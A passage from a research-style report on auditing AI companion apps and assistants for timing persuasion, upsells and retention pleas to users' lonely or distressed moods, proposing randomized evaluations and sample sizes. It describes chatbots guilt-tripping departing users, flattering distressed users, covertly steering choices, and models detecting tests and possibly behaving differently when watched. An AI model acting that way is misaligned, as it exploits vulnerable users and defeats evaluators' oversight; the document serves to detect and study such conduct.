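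The experiments have a similar gap. The replies varied but always followed a goodbye, so the experiments show that the tactics work at that moment, not that they work better then than at other times. Participants also said goodbye when a program told them to, not when they chose to, so they may have been easier to keep talking than someone who has to catch a train.

A goodbye also signals that a user intends to leave, but it doesn't reveal her mood. She may be bored, cheerful, exhausted or late for dinner, so an app that pleads with everyone who says goodbye may treat lonely and contented users alike. Such pleading can be objectionable, but it doesn't show that the app exploits a passing emotional state.

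### The comparison turns that would close the gap

An evaluator could extend the audit by changing only the user's last message. After the same opening exchanges, the evaluator would randomly assign the simulated user to say goodbye, announce a short break ("back in five minutes"), change the subject or answer the character. Each message would have a calm version and a lonely one, as in a matched-state test. The short break interrupts the conversation without ending it, so it can show whether the app reacts to any pause or only to the user leaving.

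The evaluator would also need a different way of classifying replies. Premature-exit replies such as "leaving already?" only make sense when the user is leaving, so counting them would guarantee a difference between goodbyes and other turns. The evaluator should instead compare the use of guilt, neediness and teasing with withheld information, which can appear at any turn.

These invented results show what the extra turns would add.

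| User's last message | Replies with emotional pressure, calm user | Replies with emotional pressure, lonely user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 10% | 12% |
| Goodbye | 30% | 50% |

If half of the goodbyes came from lonely users, an audit of goodbyes alone would report that the app applied pressure in 40 percent of replies. It would report the same rate for an app that applied pressure in 40 percent of replies in all four cells. The full table shows that the first app responds to both goodbyes and loneliness. A goodbye raises its rate by 20 points even for calm users, and loneliness raises it by another 20 points among users who are leaving but by only 2 points among those who are not. An evaluator who tested for mood only in the middle of conversations would miss most of the effect of loneliness.

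Measuring susceptibility would take another experiment with people. As with the charity chatbot, researchers would need to assign moods at random before the chat. Participants would then decide when to leave, and the researchers would randomize the app's reply to the goodbye. Comparing "one more thing" at a goodbye with the same words in mid-conversation would not be enough. People in mid-conversation were going to write another message anyway, so the reply can hardly increase how many do, and people will look more susceptible at a goodbye whatever their mood.

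### Apps and assistants in real conversations with distressed users

Some apps follow a fixed rule for when to try to keep users. In Rauh and colleagues' walk-through, HiWaifu showed a pop-up suggesting similar characters every time the user closed a chat. Paradot told the user that it was creating memories of her, then showed her an offer to upgrade when she clicked to see them. These attempts target moments when the user is leaving or curious, but a tester can find them by repeating the same steps. Even so, the annotators disagreed about 12 percent of the patterns that fell outside their standard categories, often because they couldn't agree on when ordinary marketing becomes manipulative.

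Replies that depend on what the user writes are harder to audit. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how chatbots respond to mood. It analyzes about 47,000 turns of real conversation, some donated by users of Replika and Character.AI and the rest from a study in which 110 people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. A language model sorted the user messages into five types, including distress about outside events, inner distress and no vulnerability, and the chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice, caring remarks and follow-up questions.

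The researchers then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each type of message. They used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from behavior to the rewards that would explain it. Chu and colleagues say the method can't reveal what a company trained its chatbot to do. Overall, the estimates predicted new conversations about as well as simple counts did.

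When users wrote about inner distress, Replika asked follow-up questions 22 percentage points more often than Character.AI. When they wrote nothing vulnerable, the gap was 4 points. Replika's rate therefore rose 18 points more than Character.AI's when users went from ordinary messages to distressed ones. This comes close to showing that Replika's questioning depends on users' momentary distress, but the 18-point figure has no published margin of error and rests on 47 Replika conversations, a few of them extremely long.

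It is unclear whether Replika's follow-up questions are bad for its users. They keep a distressed person talking, which would suit an operator that rewards long sessions. But Chu and colleagues regard such questions as good support, because they help people work through a problem instead of dwelling on it. They are more worried about GPT-4.1, whose chance of asking a follow-up question in response to inner distress fell by about 8 points a week. Over the same weeks, it increasingly set boundaries or referred people elsewhere, which is the opposite of what rewarding time spent should teach it. But GPT-4.1 was running with minimal instructions, so the result may not apply to a product built for companionship.

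The chatbots may also have responded to lasting differences between users. When people wrote about distressing events, GPT-4.1's rate of follow-up questions was 27 points lower for those who had scored high on depression, anxiety and loneliness before the study. When people wrote about inner distress, Replika's rate was 26 points higher for those same high scorers. Chu and colleagues treat both results as exploratory because the groups were small. If the results hold, data pooled across users would again mix responses to lasting traits with responses to momentary states.

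None of the seven reply types covers attempts to keep users online or sell them something, so the analysis can't show whether any of the chatbots did this more often to distressed users. An evaluator could relabel the same transcripts for such attempts and compare how often they follow each person's distressed messages with how often they follow that person's other messages. The GPT-4.1 study has about 130 turns per person. The donated transcripts are less useful for this comparison because most Replika users gave only one conversation, and they may have been distressed throughout it or not at all.

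## What logs, user reports and company documents can show

Operators have records of every message, when it was sent, and often what the user rated or bought afterwards. Outside researchers have to collect this data from volunteers. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and academic partners published several large studies of such logs. None tested whether an assistant times its attempts to influence users according to their moods, but they describe real conversations on a larger scale than experiments can.

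### What operators have found in their logs

Emotional conversations make up a small share of general assistants' use. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified 2.9 percent of about 4.5 million conversations as affective, meaning that people sought personal advice, coaching, counseling, company or romantic roleplay. Company and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 percent of all conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Companion apps may well have much higher rates.

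A few people account for much of the emotional use of ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the conversations. Each classifier is a language model that answers one question, such as whether the assistant called the user by a pet name. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations.

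*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the log study closest to exploitation. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential," the risk that a conversation leads someone to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

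Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, and about one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The more vulnerable the user, the more often the conversation had disempowerment potential. This could mean that Claude behaves worst with the people least able to resist it, but it could also be because people in a crisis ask for more help with personal decisions, where the risk was concentrated. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Many of the vulnerable users also had problems that last for months, such as abuse or debt. The researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't compare the same person on good and bad days.

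In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, risky conversations (those with moderate or severe potential) received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. The share was well below average only when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, often with signs of regret. Ratings may therefore reveal harm mainly when the user has already recognized it.

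Training on such ratings could reward the behavior, but it might not. On 360 test prompts, a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness didn't score disempowering replies much higher or lower than others.

### Why attempts can seem to follow sadness

Suppose an app offers its upgrade in 5 percent of daytime conversations and 30 percent of nighttime ones, on a fixed schedule that ignores what users write. Sad users write more at night. A log of 1,000 invented conversations might look like this.

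| Time | Sad conversations | With an offer | Other conversations | With an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80 | 4 (5%) | 720 | 36 (5%) |
| Night | 120 | 36 (30%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Total | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 60 (7.5%) |

Offers seem to be almost three times as common when users are sad, but at any given hour the app makes offers to sad and cheerful users at the same rate, so its timing contingency is zero. Comparing conversations from the same hour removes the false difference in this example because the offer schedule depends only on the hour. In a real log, the evaluator would also have to adjust for the day of the week, conversation length, the user's subscription and anything else that affects both moods and offers.

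The topics people discuss with AI assistants change with the time of day. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyzed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and found that religion and philosophy ranked higher among topics late at night. They measured topics, which are at best a rough guide to mood.

The schedule in the example may still exploit users' sadness. If offers work better on sad people, the app sells more than it would by making the same number of offers at random times. This is a timing gain, even though the app never responds to mood. The operator may have chosen night-time offers because they sold well, without knowing why. The log can't show that, but a record of how the company chose the schedule might.

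Mood also changes what people ask for. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) identified about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of them overall and in 25 percent of those about relationships. Since relationships made up 12 percent of the conversations, the rate for other topics was about 7 percent. If sad users asked about relationships 40 percent of the time, Claude would be sycophantic in about 14 percent of their conversations, even if it took no account of their mood.

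The assistant may also have helped cause the mood. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations that the users or their families considered psychologically harmful. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to do the same within the next three messages. After a romantic message from either side, conversations continued for more than twice as long. The chatbot's romantic messages may have kept people talking, but people already attached to it may have both invited those messages and stayed longer.

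Randomly assigning people to different versions of an assistant can help show whether the assistant affects their emotions. Phang's team did this with 981 people and several versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. A voice version with an engaging personality showed more emotional cues than one with a neutral personality, but its users didn't consistently show more. In a log without randomization, an evaluator can reduce the assistant's influence on the measurement by judging mood only from the first message of each conversation, before the assistant has replied. An earlier conversation could still have affected that mood.

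Heavy users can distort the totals. If 90 people each send 10 messages a week and 10 people each send 500, those ten write 85 percent of the messages. Suppose they are also lonelier than the rest and see more offers because they keep reaching the free version's usage limit. Offers will then appear more often with lonely messages in the pooled log, even if the app ignores each person's mood. As with targeting by trait, the remedy is to make the comparison within each person and then average across people, so that the ten don't dominate.

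The problems described so far create a pattern where none exists or exaggerate a real one. Errors in classifying mood can also hide a real pattern, especially when the mood is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.03 percent of messages, or 300 in a million, indicate heightened attachment. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. In a million messages, it will flag 270 correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly. If the assistant tries to influence the user after 30 percent of the messages that indicate attachment and 10 percent of the others, the rate after flagged messages will be about 14 percent, so a 20-point difference will look like a 4-point one.

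When Moore and colleagues reviewed 133 messages that a language model had labeled as violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82. Ordinary sadness is more common than violent thoughts, so false labels should be a smaller problem, but evaluators still need people to check a sample.

### Records that would allow a causal estimate

Some systems decide partly at random whether to make an offer, so that they can keep learning. If the log records both the probability of each offer and whether the system made it, an evaluator can estimate susceptibility in each mood with the weighting method from micro-randomized trials. As in those trials, the log must include moments without an offer, and the probability can't be 0 or 100 percent in the moods being studied.

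Past A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product, can show whether training made an assistant more responsive to mood. Suppose one version, trained without any reward for time spent, asks users to stay in 8 percent of conversations that open calmly and 12 percent of those that open sadly. Another version, trained to keep people talking, asks in 10 percent of the calm conversations and 25 percent of the sad ones. The first version's 4-point gap could come from topics or the time of day. The second version's gap is 11 points larger. Because randomization gives both versions a similar mix of users, topics and hours, the training caused that increase, apart from any part due to chance.

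This works best for each user's first conversation after random assignment, because the versions may later affect who returns and in what mood. Meta's test of models trained to attract heart emojis had the right design, so the company could reanalyze its results by users' mood without a new experiment, if it still has the conversations.

Knowing which model wrote each reply is useful but doesn't establish what caused a change. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations during 2025 and rose sharply around June, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They don't attribute the rise to the new models, partly because it continued over several months. Users may have become more willing to disclose problems. Better models may also have made fewer simple mistakes for people to report, so emotional conversations would make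 up a larger share of those rated.

Users can obtain some of these records themselves. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under the EU's data-protection law and donate them. The files contained the text and time of each message and the model used, and the average participant had been active for 714 days. With that much history, an evaluator could compare how ChatGPT responded to the same person in different moods. But the researchers' description of the files mentions no record of A/B tests or of the probability of any message.

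In their results, the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent, and the increase was most noticeable after the release of GPT-4o. The new model may have steered people more, but the share would also rise if conversations got longer and contained more suggestions to follow.

### Messages the user didn't ask for

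Notifications are easier to audit than replies. Each one is a separate, timestamped event, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether a friendly sentence counts as an attempt to influence the user.

Commercial systems can learn when to send notifications from the results of earlier ones. The company records what it knew about the user at the time, whether it sent a notification and whether the user opened the app. A model trained on those records predicts how the user would respond now. LinkedIn engineers described one such system in 2019. It predicted how soon users would visit the app and used the predictions to choose when to deliver notifications.

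A simple system sends a notification whenever the user is likely to open the app, so many notifications go to people who were about to open it anyway. A better system predicts what the user would do with and without the notification, and sends it when the difference is large. That difference is the user's susceptibility to the notification. An operator that improves its targeting for ordinary business reasons therefore moves closer to seeking out susceptible moments, even if its data contain no measure of mood, because the hour, the day and a recent burst of late-night use may be enough to predict them.

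A chatbot that writes first can also draw on earlier conversations. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines for customizable chatbots that Meta was training to follow up with users unprompted. A bot could follow up only within 14 days of the user starting a conversation, and only if the user had sent at least five messages. It had to stop if the user didn't answer its first follow-up. These rules depend on how much someone writes, and they don't show that Meta's bots timed their messages within the 14 days for evenings when users felt lonely.

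Chatbot messages that start a conversation can increase use. *ComPeer* (2024) tested a research chatbot for peer support that could send such messages. Its users had significantly more rounds of conversation than people with a baseline chatbot. Some of that increase is almost automatic, because every message from the chatbot gives the user something to answer. The comparison doesn't show whether the timing of the messages mattered.

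To test whether a companion app exploits low moods, an evaluator could label the user's mood at the end of each conversation as low or calm and measure how soon the app next messages that person. If it messages sooner after low moods, the evaluator would still have to rule out time of day as the cause, since conversations that end in a low mood may end later at night.

### What users notice

People can complain only about pressure they notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how often people notice a chatbot steering them. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalog in which a random fifth of the books counted as sponsored. Among participants who used a search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4 percent chose a sponsored book. That share was 61.2 percent among those who talked to a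 chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, and 40.7 percent when the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent.

The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The average score was 17.9 percent for the chatbot with plain instructions to promote and 9.5 percent for the one that hid its intent. It was 35.1 percent when participants had received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels. In that group, 55.5 percent still chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly lower than without the warning.

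These scores are averages and don't measure the share of people who detected the steering. They are low mainly because few people noticed any bias. With the chatbot that hid its intent, only 14.6 percent noticed bias, although their answers about which books it had favored were 68 percent accurate.

The number of people who report bias may also be a poor measure of how much a system steers them. About 12 percent of the people who used the search page reported bias (calculated from the published scores), although its placement of sponsored books had no significant effect on their choices. The chatbot that hid its intent nearly doubled the share who chose a sponsored book, but raised the share who reported bias by only two or three percentage points.

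Complaints about a real app would probably miss even more steering. Salvi and colleagues asked every participant directly, minutes after the conversation, whereas a dissatisfied user has to decide to complain. App users would also have to notice a pattern across weeks to recognize that offers were timed to lonely evenings, a harder task than noticing steering within one conversation. The experiment didn't measure moods, so it can't show whether people notice less steering when they are sad.

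User reports can still give an evaluator wording and situations to test. Users may also judge an app differently once they learn what it did. In the groups where the chatbot had promoted books, the share of participants who preferred their book to a $1 bonus fell by about 5 percentage points after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. An evaluator with access to logs could similarly show users when their offers arrived and ask whether they objected.

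### Leaked documents and lawsuits

Company documents can reveal plans that users cannot see. In May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked document that Facebook executives in Australia had prepared for an advertiser. It described how the company could tell when teenagers felt stressed, insecure or worthless. Facebook called the article misleading and said it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used it to target ads. It also acknowledged that the research had not followed its usual review process.

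The document is evidence that Facebook could estimate teenagers' emotions and was willing to tell an advertiser that it could. This is compatible with Facebook's statement that no ads were targeted based on emotion. An investigator would have needed records of which ads teenagers saw, when they saw them, and what Facebook had inferred about their emotions at the time to determine whether that statement was true.

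Current lawsuits make broader claims about chatbots. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, each in its own state courts. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safer than it was and failed to protect vulnerable users. According to Arizona's complaint, OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as if it cared about users and to keep them, minors among them, talking for longer. The complaint also accuses ChatGPT of drawing personal details out of minors and sometimes urging them not to tell their families. OpenAI says it has safeguards and continues to strengthen them. The courts have not yet ruled.

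The states argue in part that people come to trust a reassuring, agreeable chatbot, which gives its replies more influence when those people are vulnerable. Proving that users are susceptible in this way wouldn't establish that ChatGPT times its behavior to their moods, because it could be equally agreeable with everyone at all times and still fit that description.

Kentucky's case against Character.AI is mostly about the content of replies. The state sued in January and released previously redacted passages in October, according to *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026). The complaint alleges that in 2025 chatbots told one user to starve and encouraged another to self-harm. Oberoi tried the app and couldn't reproduce this behavior, but the company had added safety measures since the alleged conversations. The complaint also cites an email in which a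 user reported a chatbot's aggressive replies to the company. If the email is genuine, it shows that Character.AI received a warning. Neither the email nor the quoted conversations show how common such replies were, because lawyers choose examples for their severity. Estimating a rate would require a sample that wasn't chosen that way.

Lawsuits could eventually produce better evidence than they have so far. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* reports that a court has coordinated multiple mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. If cases like these reach discovery, when each side can demand the other's records, plaintiffs could request records of what OpenAI rewarded during training and what its A/B tests found. An internal message noting that lonely users buy more would be strong evidence of what a company knew, and a plan to act on it would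 be evidence of intent. Investigators would still need logs or tests to find out how often the product treated lonely users differently.

A company's system could exploit users' moods even if the company's files contain no message about doing so. Moore and colleagues note that chatbot companies often deny optimizing for time spent. These denials may accurately describe the companies' goals, but a model trained on users' ratings could still learn to keep sad people talking if those conversations received the most thumbs up.

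## How to test a deployed assistant for exploitative timing

An evaluator could test a deployed assistant for exploitative timing with three randomized experiments. The first changes the emotional state that the assistant sees and counts its influence attempts. The second withholds some of the influence attempts that the assistant drafts for real users and measures what those users then do. The third sends the assistant's unprompted messages at random times instead of the times it chose. This combination is a proposal, and a short literature search found no trial of it, though the search could have missed one.

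Parts of this test have precedents. Jiang and colleagues varied the customer's apparent state but did not use real customers. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie and Converse, 2026) showed that this kind of trial is practical for a language-model tool. For five weeks, the trial repeatedly randomized whether each of 25 psychotherapy students got AI feedback after practicing on simulated patients.

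The closest experiment with people is *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-four people wore a VR headset and argued with a chatbot about opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received readings of their heart rate and pupil size. Participants didn't know this was possible during the first two of their four conversations, when they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the readings and 2.33 without. Across all four, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with readings and 12 of 46 without.

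This doesn't show that information about people's states made the chatbot more persuasive, because the version with readings was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. The other version had neither the readings nor the instructions. The chatbot also argued in every conversation, so the experiment varied how it tried to persuade people but not when.

### What to decide before collecting data

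An evaluator who picks definitions after seeing the results could find exploitation in almost any assistant. Evaluators should therefore publish a dated plan beforehand, stating the definitions, the main comparison and the smallest difference that would matter.

**Decision points.** The decision points are each of the assistant's turns for replies and, for notifications, each hour in which the app is allowed to send one. Some turns should not count, such as when the user asks what the paid version costs and mentioning it simply answers her question. If a user writes about harming herself, the evaluator should leave that turn out of every experiment, just as HeartSteps never sent suggestions to people who might be driving.

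The evaluator has to measure the user's emotional state from what came before the assistant's reply, because the reply can change it. With simulated users, the evaluator sets the state. With real users, a classifier can read their messages up to that turn, and an occasional mood survey can check the classifier. Users should count as lonely when they are lonelier than their own average, or else chronically lonely people will dominate the lonely group. A second classifier from a different company can also check the first. When Chu and colleagues had one relabel a fifth of their data, it agreed with the original on 86.5 percent of users' states.

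The definition of an influence attempt should be clear enough that two people working independently would code a reply the same way. For example, a reply contains an attempt if at least one sentence asks or pressures the user to stay, return, buy, agree or give a high rating when the user hadn't asked about that. Coders can separately record whether the attempt uses the user's emotional state as a reason, but the main measure should be whether the reply contains an attempt, because coders can judge that more consistently.

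**Blind coding.** Coders should see only the assistant's reply, with any sentence that reveals the user's emotional state removed. Chu and colleagues labeled users' messages and chatbots' replies in separate passes, which helps. But their coder still saw up to four earlier turns and so could often tell how the user felt.

Blind coders can still be inaccurate. Chu's coder found only about a third of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere. If a coder missed two-thirds of influence attempts in every emotional state, the measured gap between states would shrink but not change direction. Unequal error rates, like those of the detectors Jiang and colleagues trained, could hide or reverse the gap. People should check a sample from each state, and the evaluator should publish the error rates for each state.

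### Change the state that the assistant sees

This matched-state test uses simulated users to measure the timing contingency. It randomly gives the assistant either the lonely or the calm version of a request, so the hour, the topic and the user's personality can't explain a difference in attempt rates, except by chance.

Each conversation should use a separate account, since an assistant with memory could remember the user's mood from one test in the next. Some accounts should be several weeks old, with a history of ordinary conversations, because an app may start selling only once users are attached to a character.

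### Withhold some attempts from real users

To measure susceptibility, the evaluator needs real people and a program that sits between them and the assistant:

1. The assistant drafts a reply as usual.
2. The program checks the draft for an influence attempt and records the user's state from her earlier messages.
3. If there is an attempt, the program prepares a neutral version that keeps everything else, including any sympathy.
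4. It sends one of the two versions at random.
5. It records whether she stays, buys or comes back within a period fixed in advance.

The attempt's effect in that state is the difference between what users do after each version. Rewriting may make a reply read worse, which could drive people away, so the program should produce both versions by rewriting the original reply, once with the attempt and once without it.

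Researchers can randomize the assistant's next message at a particular turn and estimate its effect separately for different kinds of conversation, such as civil and hostile ones. Giving some users a pushy assistant and others a restrained one would miss these differences, because users also affect how a conversation goes. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) gives the example of a therapist and an internet troll who both get a chatbot with instructions to be rude. The therapist calms it down, while the troll trades insults with it. Any difference between the rude and civil conversations would then partly reflect the difference between the two users.

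Fresh and Shin point out that such an estimate applies only to the turns at which researchers intervened, which here are the turns at which the assistant drafted an attempt. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the attempts that users actually face. If the assistant picks its moments well, users will look more susceptible at those turns than they usually are in the same mood. The evaluator therefore can't put the results directly into the covariance formula, which needs the effect at an average moment in each state. And if the assistant never makes offers to users who are calm, the evaluator will have no offers to withhold from them.

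### Shuffle the messages that it sends unprompted

Timing gain is easiest to measure in notifications, because a program can reschedule them without disrupting a conversation. For each user, the evaluator randomly alternates between weeks on the app's own schedule and weeks on a shuffled one, keeping the number and wording of messages the same. The design resembles the second Ally trial, but every message stays in its randomly assigned group, and the evaluator measures whatever outcome the operator rewards.

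A live system schedules messages as the week goes on, so its weekly total isn't known in advance. The program can take the number of messages from the user's last week on the app's own schedule and send that many at random times within the permitted hours. The weekly totals under the two schedules will then be about equal, unless the app's sending rate is changing quickly.

A useful addition is a group that receives each message at its original hour but on a random day. If the app's schedule beats the full shuffle but not this one, its advantage comes from the time of day. If it beats both, the app is choosing days well, which makes the user's mood a more likely explanation, though weekends could also explain the result.

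If the app already avoids people in low moods, shuffling the timing would send those people more sales messages, which is an ethical problem. The evaluator should therefore first use simulated users or past logs to check whether the app favors low moments, and shuffle only if it does.

A gentler alternative is to delete sales attempts at low moments until they are no more common than at calm ones. In the worked example, the app made attempts at 10 percent of calm moments and 40 percent of low ones, which added 0.96 purchases per hundred decision points. With attempts at 10 percent of both, it would add 0.36. The difference of 0.6 is the number of purchases per hundred decision points produced by the extra attempts at low moments. This differs from the timing gain because it comes partly from making fewer attempts, but it may matter more to a regulator.

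### Check whether the assistant is learning to do it

A single test can't show whether the assistant always had a habit or is picking it up, so the evaluator repeats the experiment with simulated users every few weeks, on both the live assistant and a frozen copy that receives no further training or changes to its instructions. Suppose the frozen copy always makes attempts 5 points more often with lonely users than with calm ones, while the live version's gap grows from 5 points to 10. Then something that happened after the copy was made has changed how the live version responds to loneliness.

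Without a frozen copy of the assistant for comparison, a tester could mistake ordinary fluctuation in its behavior for learning. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) used fixed grading instructions to track 20 kinds of misbehavior in OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The typical category varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation.

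A growing gap could also come from an engineer's edit, so the evaluator needs a dated list of changes to the assistant. Learning from sales is a more convincing explanation if the gap grows only in the emotional states in which offers sell.

An assistant with memory can also adapt to one person while the underlying model stays the same. An evaluator could give some simulated users a history of accepting offers when lonely and others a history of accepting them when calm, then check whether the assistant times later offers to match each user's history. The operator should keep the simulated users' conversations out of its training data, since the test might otherwise teach the live assistant to target lonely users.

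### Ask users later whether they endorse it

To judge whether the influence serves users, the evaluator has to ask them, and can't treat a lack of complaints as approval.

In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics. They could flag any reply that seemed manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged a reply that actually was. Participants flagged only 4 percent of the replies that used excessive agreement or flattery, and they followed 77 percent of the recommendations in those replies.

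About a month after the trial, the evaluator could show each user what she bought, when the offers arrived and how she seemed to feel at the time, then ask whether she would want similar offers in similar moments. Since many people dislike all sales messages, the evaluator should measure how much more often users object to offers made when they seemed to be in a low mood than to other offers. Cancellations and refunds provide a second measure that doesn't depend on what people say.

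The delay matters because the influence may still be affecting users when the evaluator asks. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that some effects of manipulative replies persisted at a one-week follow-up. The evaluator should also ask some users while they are lonely, because calm people may misjudge what they want when they feel that way.

### How many observations each experiment needs

An experiment should be large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference it is looking for, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

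n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

observations, where 7.85 is the constant for those two risks. If an assistant makes attempts in 10 percent of calm conversations and 15 percent of lonely ones, the formula gives about 680 conversations per state.

That assumes the conversations are independent. If each simulated user has 20 conversations, those conversations will resemble one another, so the evaluator learns less from each. With a within-user correlation of 0.05, the required number of conversations grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 1,330 per state from 67 simulated users. This figure is conservative for a matched-state test, because the same simulated users appear in both states and some of the differences between users cancel out.

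The table applies the same method to the other experiments. Only the second row accounts for the similarity between conversations from the same user; the other figures treat observations as independent. Purchase rates assume that 5 percent of users would buy without any attempt.

| What the evaluator wants to detect | Invented difference | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Timing contingency | Attempts in 10% of calm conversations, 15% of lonely ones | 680 conversations per state |
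| The same, with 20 conversations per simulated user | Same | 1,330 conversations per state |
| Growth in the contingency | Gap of 5 points in the frozen copy, 10 in the live version | 1,470 conversations in each of four groups |
| A large difference in susceptibility | An attempt adds 2 points when calm, 10 when low | 350 drafted attempts in each of four groups |
| A smaller difference in susceptibility | An attempt adds 2 points when calm, 4 when low | 4,750 drafted attempts in each of four groups |
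| Timing gain | 0.384 points | 58,000 decision points per schedule |

With the timing gain from the worked example, random timing would raise the purchase rate from 5 to 5.576 percent, and the app's own timing would raise it to 5.96 percent. Because the two resulting rates are so close, the experiment would need 725 volunteers, each supplying four decision points a day for 40 days.

An assistant's behavior is much easier to test than its effect on users. The timing-gain experiment needs about 85 times as many observations per group as the basic test of timing contingency, and all of them come from real people. The companion app in the opening case made offers in one in ten ordinary conversations and one in three lonely ones. Testing it would take only about 45 simulated conversations per state.

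Real effects may also be smaller than invented ones. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) studied 3,160 people recruited to use a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their position on universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation.

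A simple comparison of two groups would need about 120 people in each to detect the larger effect and 13,600 in each to detect the smaller one. The study detected the smaller effect with fewer people, perhaps because it could account for their starting views. Political opinions may be harder to shift than a decision to stay online for another ten minutes, but the result is still a reason to plan for small effects.

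A sensible evaluator would start with simulated users and ask for a trial with real users only if the assistant responds to the simulated users' moods.

### When the model recognizes a test

Simulated users are cheap to test with, but a model may treat them differently from real customers. It might behave better because it detects an evaluation, or worse because it infers that no real person can be hurt. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each family of closed models, the newest scored highest. Li and colleagues regard these scores as an upper limit on how well a model would detect tests without being asked.

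Pressuring a lonely person is an obvious thing to test for, so a model might become especially careful in the lonely conversations. That would shrink or even reverse the measured gap.

A test's usefulness depends heavily on how artificial it looks. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of conversations from standard evaluations as tests, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions, but only 5.38 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. When the researchers kept the messages from real conversations and had the model write only the next reply, it labeled 5.12 percent as tests, almost the same as for real use.

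An evaluator could build the experiment from conversations like these by taking real openings, with the users' permission, and changing only the sentence that reveals the person's mood. The edited sentence might look out of place, so the evaluator should also ask the model to tell edited conversations from unedited ones, and publish its score next to the main result.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research from the same year in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

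A model may recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and real ones. If a model seems to recognize the test, finding no difference between its behavior after lonely messages and after neutral ones is only weak evidence that it doesn't exploit timing. Real logs are a partial check, because the evaluator can see whether attempts to influence users follow lonely messages more often there than in the test.

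### Other ways to get the wrong answer

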